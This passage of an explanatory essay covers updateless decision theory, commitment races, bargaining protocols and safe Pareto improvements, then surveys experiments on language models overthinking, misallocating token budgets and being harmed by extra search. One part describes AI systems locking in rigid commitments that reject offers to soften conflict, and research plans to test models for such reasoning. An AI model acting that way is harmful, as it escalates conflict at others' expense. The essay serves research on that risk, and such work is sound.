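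These successes depend on choosing the policy at the right stage. If the agent already knows the digit of π when it chooses, it will refuse to pay. If it chooses too early, its probability estimates may be so poor that it picks an absurd policy. Suppose the agent will learn the digit at step 50 but can't judge a complicated bargaining problem sensibly until step 200. A policy chosen before step 50 handles the wager well but may ruin the bargaining, while one chosen after step 200 handles the bargaining well but refuses to pay in the wager.

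Demski gives no rule for choosing the stage, but one example suggests how early it might have to be. An agent's creator examines the agent's program and runs it only if the agent will plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather do it than not exist. It will choose a policy of planting flowers only if it chooses before it has worked out that it exists.

One commenter on the post suggests adding an even earlier stage that decides how to use the early stage. Another replies that this would better protect the agent from harmful knowledge but leave more of the decision to a stage that knows very little. The agent could find the right stage by studying its problems carefully, but by then it would have learned the facts it was supposed to ignore.

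The method seems to fail on one problem at every stage. Demski's agent sometimes acts at random in order to learn. In the "troll bridge" problem, a troll blows up a bridge only if the agent crosses it as one of these random experiments, so a deliberate crossing is safe. But suppose the agent could prove that crossing is bad. It would then cross only as an experiment, and crossing would indeed be bad. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, this reasoning can itself become a proof that crossing is bad, and the agent stops crossing. Choosing the policy earlier only delays the discovery of this proof. (Demski had not checked the argument in detail.)

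The method also has trouble when two agents use it on each other. Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, describes two updateless agents as in "a race to make the most uninformed decision". An updateless agent has the upper hand against one that adapts to what it learns, but when both are updateless, neither wants to look at the other's policy before choosing its own. Each also has less time to choose, and choosing a whole policy is harder than choosing a single act.

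Two agents might try to cooperate by choosing the policy they would both want if they knew nothing about their own positions. But if they start with different beliefs, they may imagine this ignorance differently. Demski points out that neither can find out what the other is imagining without giving up some of its own ignorance.

### Deciding what to ignore

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Martín Soto, 2024) argues that an updateless agent still has to decide which facts should influence its choices. Making its choices depend more on what it learns helps it respond to others but also makes it easier for them to exploit.

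In a discussion of Soto's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky repeats the updateless theorists' point that an agent that keeps to its policy doesn't need to avoid information. Soto agrees, but points out that the agent must decide in advance how to react to each possible fact, using only its early beliefs.

For example, suppose Ann and Bob play the version of chicken in which a driver who refuses to look always goes straight, and Ann thinks Bob will look with probability h. Refusing to look gives her 4 if he looks and 0 if he doesn't, for an average of 4h. Looking gives her 2 if he looks and 1 if he doesn't, for an average of 1 + h. She should therefore refuse if h is above 1/3. If Ann and Bob each believe the other has a 50% chance of looking, both refuse and they crash. Each has correctly followed the policy that looked best at the start, so the crash comes from their mistaken beliefs. Ann could have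 improved her estimate of h by thinking about Bob, but he might then have exploited what she learned.

Soto doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem. As a Go program improves, it beats humans more easily but gets no better at beating a copy of itself. Agents that are better at coordinating may also be better at tricking each other out of a slightly larger share. This is a reason not to assume that clever agents will coordinate, though it doesn't establish whether their ability to coordinate or to trick each other will grow faster.

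Another participant in the discussion proposes that agents should ignore their observations when choosing a policy but use everything they compute. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto replies that computation and observation may be hard to separate, and that rivals may not follow the same rule. Chicken supports the second point, because Bob can still exploit Ann's foresight. Under the proposal, Ann has no reason to avoid thinking because she accepts this loss.

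### Is there a deadline?

Agents with no deadline can take all the time they need to choose a sound policy. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, argues that rival commitments are harmless to an agent until it reads them, so each agent should commit before simulating its rivals. The only other deadline comes when an agent's deliberation has become so long that no other agent has enough computing power to simulate it.

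In the first example, this would make s equal to 1, and Ann could safely think for another step. But it fails if Bob's commitment can affect her even when she doesn't know about it. If he can use the extra time to occupy a disputed territory, for example, she will lose by waiting even if she never thinks about him.

The post also proposes a way to limit the damage if two commitments turn out to be incompatible. Two agents each commit to demanding a share of a pie. Each destroys anything the other takes beyond what is left after its own demand, then destroys another half a point of the other's share for every point by which it ends up short of that demand. If both demand 51%, each ends up with 47%, and if both demand 60%, each ends up with 20%. A small overlap between demands therefore does much less damage than a war, but a large one still does a lot.

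Four days after publishing the post, its author reported a possibly fatal flaw in the argument. Suppose Ann makes an exception for rivals who committed without considering whether she would make one. The exception saves her from fighting these rivals, and it can't encourage them because they didn't take it into account. But if everyone makes this exception, an agent that commits without thinking gets whatever it demands, and committing early is an advantage again. The author also became less sure that an agent could plan its own commitment without accidentally imagining its rivals' commitments. These problems leave mainly the proposal for limiting the damage intact.

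### Refusing to reward an early commitment

Agents would have less reason to race if committing early didn't benefit them. A commenter on the same post argues that refusing an unfair offer punishes the earlier decision to make it, even if whoever made the decision can no longer change it.

Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing 10 units and Ann regards 5 each as fair. If Bob commits to demanding 9, she could accept with probability 0.55 and otherwise refuse, leaving both with nothing. He then averages 4.95, so he would do better to ask for 5. When he demands 9, Ann averages 0.55, compared with 1 if she always accepted. But if he foresees her policy, he won't demand 9.

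The policy has no such benefit against a rival who committed before thinking about it. It also doesn't settle what is fair, but it can reduce the losses from disagreements about fairness. In the example with the two bargaining solutions, Bob could accept Ann's demand for 6.25 slightly less than 80% of the time, to keep her average payoff just below the 5 he thinks she deserves. Bargaining would then fail about one time in five, whereas two rigid commitments would always end in conflict. A rival who regards such refusals as bullying might commit to punishing them too.

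### Conditional and delayed commitments

A commitment can depend on what others have committed to. In chicken, each driver could commit to going straight unless the other committed first. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could commit to cooperating only with someone who has made the same commitment, like Tennenholtz's programs that cooperate with exact copies of themselves.

Such commitments work only if each agent can verify the other's in time. DiGiovanni (2026) warns in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that the ability to make credible commitments could also make conflict worse. (CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group.) In the agenda's example, two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

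A proposal called the boomerang protocol deals with this delay by making every commitment provisional at first. Agents register their commitments in a shared system that records the time. They can withdraw a commitment for a fixed period, say one minute, after which it becomes binding. Each agent submits its final decision in sealed form before the period ends and reveals it afterwards. Only the agent that registered later may make its decision depend on the other agent's.

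Suppose that at one second past noon Ann registers a commitment to go straight, and a second later Bob registers the same commitment before seeing hers. Bob can submit a decision to withdraw his commitment if Ann doesn't withdraw hers. Ann keeps hers, so Bob's lapses and he swerves. Ann gets 4 and Bob gets 1, and they avoid a crash. Another rule lets the earlier agent accept a condition on the later one's commitment, so they can still agree on something better for both.

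The protocol doesn't remove the advantage of being first, but it allows an agent to register immediately and think afterwards. In the race between Ann and Bob, each could then use the extra step of thought before the commitment became binding, which would raise their average payoffs from 1.7 to 2.3. The main difficulty is getting everyone to use the system, because an agent that can make a binding commitment elsewhere has a reason to do so. Agents that only predict each other and share no system can't use the protocol.

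### Revising a commitment after learning of new possibilities

An agent may commit too early because it hasn't thought of some possibility, rather than because it has judged that possibility unlikely. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), propose that when such an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it should revise the beliefs it started with and work out which policy would have been best given those revised beliefs. It would still ignore ordinary evidence about which possibility is real.

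For example, suppose Ann thought Bob had a 1/2 chance of looking, and so committed to going straight. It then occurs to her for the first time that some drivers enjoy crashing. If she had known this at the start, she would have given Bob only a 1/4 chance of looking. Looking would then have been worth 1.25 to her and refusing to look only 1, so she drops her commitment.

One objection is that a commitment is less valuable if there is any way to revoke it. Macé and colleagues reply that the agent loses nothing in the relevant sense, because it follows the policy it would have chosen at the start with its present awareness. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but if Bob knows how Ann revises her policy, he can still benefit by telling her about drivers who enjoy crashing. Soto therefore sees the approach as a way to find safer partial commitments, not as an escape from the trade-off.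 *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) has since defended the approach.

### Making conflict less costly

Recent work at the Center on Long-Term Risk focuses on what happens if commitments clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. DiGiovanni argues that such changes can make conflict less harmful without giving either side more bargaining power or requiring the sides to agree on what is fair.

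Suppose two drivers in a game of chicken send representatives to play for them, and agree to replace any crash with a minor collision that gives each driver a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0. If the representatives still swerve half the time, as in the original mixed equilibrium, each driver's average payoff rises from 2 to 2.125. But if they adjust to the smaller danger, they swerve only a third of the time, and the average falls to 1.67. The improvement is safe only if the representatives keep playing as though a real crash were at stake.

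Agents may find it hard to identify these improvements or prove that they are following them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study improvements that rely on promises others can later check were kept, in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*. For some cases they find efficient ways to determine whether such an improvement exists, and for others they prove that the problem is computationally hard.

Timing matters for this remedy too. DiGiovanni warns that AI systems, or the people directing them, might lock in commitments that rule out a safe Pareto improvement before anyone has proposed one. For example, an agent committed to treating any request to soften a conflict as a sign of weakness might reject the offer and demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* reports that the group held a workshop in February on how AI companies could make these improvements more likely, and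 used the feedback in its April agenda. DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) sets out a plan for testing whether AI models already behave or reason in ways that would obstruct such improvements.

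## What experiments with language models show about longer reasoning

Experiments show that longer reasoning can use up a language model's budget on the wrong questions or replace a right answer with a wrong one. To show that reasoning also does harm by changing how other agents respond, researchers have to control what those agents know.

Most of the models below write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Researchers measure the length of this reasoning in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. Each token takes computing time, so longer reasoning costs users more money and delays the answer.

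### Teaching a model what reasoning is worth

In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues turned Russell and Wefald's value of computation into a training reward. The reward for a chain of reasoning is the increase it produces in the logarithm of the probability of the right answer, minus a penalty for each token. Raising that probability from 10% to 80% adds about 2.1 to the reward before the penalty, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds only 0.12, so a long chain is rarely worth its penalty when the model is already likely to be right.

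The model wrote four chains for each question, and the researchers trained it further on those that scored above average. They compared the result with STaR, a method that trains on any chain leading to the right answer, however long. The tests covered science, common sense, arithmetic and logic:

| Model | Training method | Accuracy score | Tokens of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
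| Llama 3.2, 3B | Charge for each token | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Charge for each token | 63.5% | 146 |

The models used 23% and 32% fewer tokens. The gains in accuracy are within the margin of error, but the penalty evidently didn't make the models worse. They also learned to shorten their reasoning more on easy questions than on hard ones. This way of adjusting length is a rule worked out in advance, like the rules that let a single agent avoid the regress. The researchers need the right answers to calculate the reward, but the trained model can decide how long to think without them.

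### Dividing a budget between questions

A model with one token budget for several questions also has to decide which questions to spend tokens on. Suppose it has 3,000 tokens and faces one 2-point question that takes 3,000 tokens and three 10-point questions that take 1,000 each. It earns 2 points if it starts with the 2-point question and 30 if it skips that question and answers the other three.

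In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models mathematics exams of this kind. Five were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and two were preview versions of DeepSeek-V4. The models saw every question and its point value at the start and could answer in any order. In the table, a correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 means later questions always got fewer tokens.

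| Questions in the exam | Correlation of tokens with position | Correlation of tokens with points | Share of questions that open models seriously attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 80% |
| 10 | −0.38 | 0.04 | 61% |
| 20 | −0.48 | 0.11 | 40% |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order until the tokens ran out, and the points had almost no effect on how they did so. In one set of ten-question exams, they spent 32% of their tokens on questions that the same model had got wrong even with up to 40,960 tokens for that question alone. Telling the open models to plan raised the share of questions they attempted in the longest exams from 40% to 54%, but didn't lead them to put more effort into the questions worth more points.

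When answering twenty questions together, every model scored lower than when it answered each one separately with an equal share of the budget, by an average of 5 percentage points. Poor budgeting may not explain all of this loss, because questions answered separately also can't distract from one another. An unlimited budget would remove most of the loss, so the limited budget is one cause. Misjudgment is another, because a model that correctly judged what each question needed could have divided the same budget better.

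In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Dipta (2026) had 20 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini families, commit to a plan before answering anything. They ran ten of the models both with and without extended reasoning. Each model chose which of about 30 equally valuable problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to give each. Its total budget was half the tokens it had used when it solved them all separately. The researchers scored the plans on a scale where a random order gets 0 and a planner who knows which problems the model can solve, and how many tokens each takes, gets 1.

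The plans averaged 0.10 when the model could use as many tokens as it needed on each problem until the budget ran out, and −0.60 when it had to keep to the amounts in the plan. Under the stricter rule, a model that sets aside 2,000 tokens for a problem that takes 2,500 earns nothing and still loses the 2,000. The drop is better evidence of bad estimates than the negative score itself, since both scores come from the same plans. Al Nazi and Dipta recovered 57% of the drop just by dividing each plan's budget equally among the chosen problems. The negative score doesn't mean that the models planned worse than chance, because the random plans never had to fix an amount for each problem. Extended reasoning generally made models better at solving the problems, but not consistently better at planning.

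Training can improve how a model divides a limited number of tokens among problems. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) taught a model with 1.5 billion parameters to predict how many tokens a problem would take and to skip problems that weren't worth attempting. On three-problem tests with the harder problems first and a limit of 512 tokens, its average score rose from 0.15 to 0.93 out of 3. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model more than 400 times as large, scored 0.49. Predicting token use helped mainly when the limit was tight. At 1,024 tokens, a version trained only on whether its answers were right scored slightly higher (1.19 against 1.12).

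Deciding whether to compute may itself take reasoning. In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) let models buy a richer set of rules for predicting a sequence. If the richer set gains 0.5 per round and costs 4, it is worth buying with ten rounds left but not with six. Even when the prompt stated the gain, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters largely ignored the price unless they reasoned first. Three models that reasoned at length weighed the stated gain against the price and the remaining rounds in about the right proportions. When the prompt omitted the gain, the only model that finished its reasoning couldn't estimate it.

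### When longer reasoning loses a right answer

If accuracy falls, the extra reasoning has negative gross value. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, produced such falls with very easy questions. In a typical prompt, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asked how many fruits it had, a question whose answer was always 2.

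Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning. As the researchers asked for more reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with irrelevant mathematics in the prompt, and to about 80% with irrelevant code. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was stable with the mathematics and improved with the code. In their written reasoning, models considered the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant details and tried to use them, which may explain why accuracy fell.

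Gema and colleagues also ran models without specifying how long to reason, collected five answers to each question, and compared accuracy by length of reasoning. When questions included five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was about 70% for the answers with the shortest reasoning and 30% for those with the longest. This is weaker evidence that reasoning caused the mistakes, because a model may reason for longer when it is already having trouble with a question. On logic puzzles, the two methods gave different results. Asking for more reasoning improved some models' accuracy, but when no length was specified, those models' longer answers tended to be worse.

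The harm also depends on the task. The researchers found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. When models predicted students' grades, longer reasoning led some models to rely on misleading features, but a few worked examples largely corrected this.

### Do newer models still show it?

Studies from 2026 find similar losses on other tasks. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, tested open models that reason about images. They cut each chain of reasoning after every step and made the model answer at once, which showed when it first had the right answer and whether it later lost it. One of the models, MM-Eureka, had these accuracies:

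| Test | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopping at the first right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMCBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 86.0% |
| MMStar | 60.3% | 64.0% | 71.6% |
| MathVerse | 38.6% | 48.2% | 59.5% |

Full reasoning was better than none in all three tests, so it had positive gross value overall. The loss comes from continuing after the right answer appears. Nobody could use the rule in the last column in practice, because it requires knowing the right answer.

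That column also counts lucky guesses. Suppose a model guesses afresh at each of five steps, with a 25% chance of being right each time. It will hit the right answer at least once 76% of the time, but its final answer will be right only 25% of the time, even though further reasoning did no harm. Caldarella and colleagues partly address this problem by reporting that models lost right answers more often on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice questions (11%), where lucky guesses are easier. They also found that ordinary methods for stopping early saved tokens without preventing these losses.

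*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports that six reasoning models ended 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below their highest measured accuracy. These figures may be too high, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to exceed the true peak. According to *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), overthinking begins at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones.

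Models released since 2025 can therefore still lose accuracy by reasoning for too long. But these studies don't repeat the counting questions, so they don't show whether the strongest commercial models of 2026 would still fail them.

### Extra search that makes an agent worse

Language models can also search before they act, by trying out several possible actions and choosing the one that seems to lead to the best result. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, tested this with three small models on six tasks. Three of the results for Qwen3-4B show how much the effect varies:

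| Task | Success without search | Success with search | When the model searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (answering questions from several documents) | 49.0% | 97.0% | At every step |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 37.0% | 32.2% | When its sampled choices disagreed |
| Plancraft (planning) | 29.8% | 16.3% | Within a fixed token budget |

Good's theorem doesn't rule out harm to these agents from further search, because the same model both proposes and judges their actions. If the model's representation of the situation is wrong, searching may only increase its confidence in a bad action. This harm comes from error, like the loss from trusting an unreliable test for primes.

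Li and colleagues found that greater uncertainty sometimes goes with a smaller benefit from searching, although many systems are designed to search when the model seems uncertain, on the assumption that more computation will help then. On FEVER, the correlation between uncertainty and the benefit of searching was 0.43 for Llama 3.1 and −0.16 for Phi-3.5. A model may be uncertain because it has several good options, which a search can compare, or because it lacks the evidence to judge any of them.

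The researchers therefore trained a simple rule for each model and task, using trials that compared the results of searching and not searching from the same position. The rule had the highest average success rate of the seven search methods in 16 of 18 cases. On FEVER, it raised Qwen3-4B's success rate to 49.8%, while reversing the rule lowered the rate to 13.0%. On Plancraft, the rule reached only 23.3%, and all seven methods did worse than no search.

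### Telling strategic harm from error

None of these experiments has a second player with its own interests, so the losses can't be strategic. Two 2025 papers, *Corrupted by Reasoning* and *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed*, compare models in public-goods games and report that reasoning models tend to cooperate less. Less cooperation alone doesn't show that other players' responses made reasoning harmful.

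In a public-goods game, each player decides how much to put into a shared pot, which grows and is divided equally. Suppose four players have 10 units each and the pot doubles. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 20. A player who reasons that each unit they contribute returns only half a unit to them will keep all 10, and ends up with 25 while the others get 15. If all four reason this way, each ends up with 10.

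Players in the group that reasoned each earned half as much as those in the other group, because reasoning changed the models' own choices. No player responded to another's reasoning. By keeping the money, each player raised its own payoff by 5 and lowered each of the other three players' payoffs by 5.

Reasoning causes strategic harm only if the partner behaves differently because the model can reason. To test this, an experimenter has to vary separately whether the model reasons and whether the partner thinks it does. The earlier guessing game about prime numbers shows what the results might look like. Player 1's payoffs are:

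| | Player 2 thinks player 1 can't compute | Player 2 thinks player 1 can compute |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 can't compute** | 3 | 2 |
| **Player 1 can compute** | 6 | 2 |

Player 1 loses by computing only if player 2's belief changes too. Comparing only the top-left and bottom-right cells would show the loss but not its cause, and testing only the left column would suggest that computing is always good. If computing lowered player 1's payoff within a column, where player 2's belief is fixed, the cause would be error.

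In repeated games, the experimenter must hold the partner's strategy fixed, not its moves. Suppose a model plays 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat, with the payoffs used earlier and no discounting. It gets 60 if it always cooperates. If longer reasoning leads it to defect in every round, it gets 5 in the first round and −3 in each of the other 19, for a total of −52. The partner's moves change, but its strategy doesn't, and it has no information about the model's reasoning. The loss comes from the model's error in not accounting for retaliation. The harm would be strategic if the partner played tit for tat against a model it believed couldn't reason, but defected from the start against one it believed could.

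Bargaining allows a similar test. Suppose a model refuses any offer below 4 units out of 10 when it answers immediately, but accepts 1 after reasoning. If the other side makes its offers without knowing whether the model will reason, reasoning can only help, because 1 is better than nothing. If the other side knows, it can offer 4 when the model answers immediately and 1 when it reasons, so reasoning lowers the model's payoff by 3. Observing only that the model accepts lower offers after reasoning doesn't show this loss.

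When models write programs that can read each other's code, the experimenter can vary what each program is able to read. In chicken, for example, a program that predicts its opponent's move could be tested against programs that can't read its code and then against programs that can. Like Ann's foresight, the prediction should help in the first case and hurt in the second.

Asking a model which boxes it would take in Newcomb's problem reveals its disposition but can't show a loss, because no predictor acts on a forecast. To test for a loss, an experimenter would run copies of the model in advance and fill the opaque box only if they took that box alone. If longer reasoning switched the model from one box to two, its payoff would fall from $1,000,000 to $1,000. The experimenter could then repeat the test with contents that didn't depend on the forecast. The same switch would then gain the model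 $1,000, which would show that the earlier loss came from the predictor's response.
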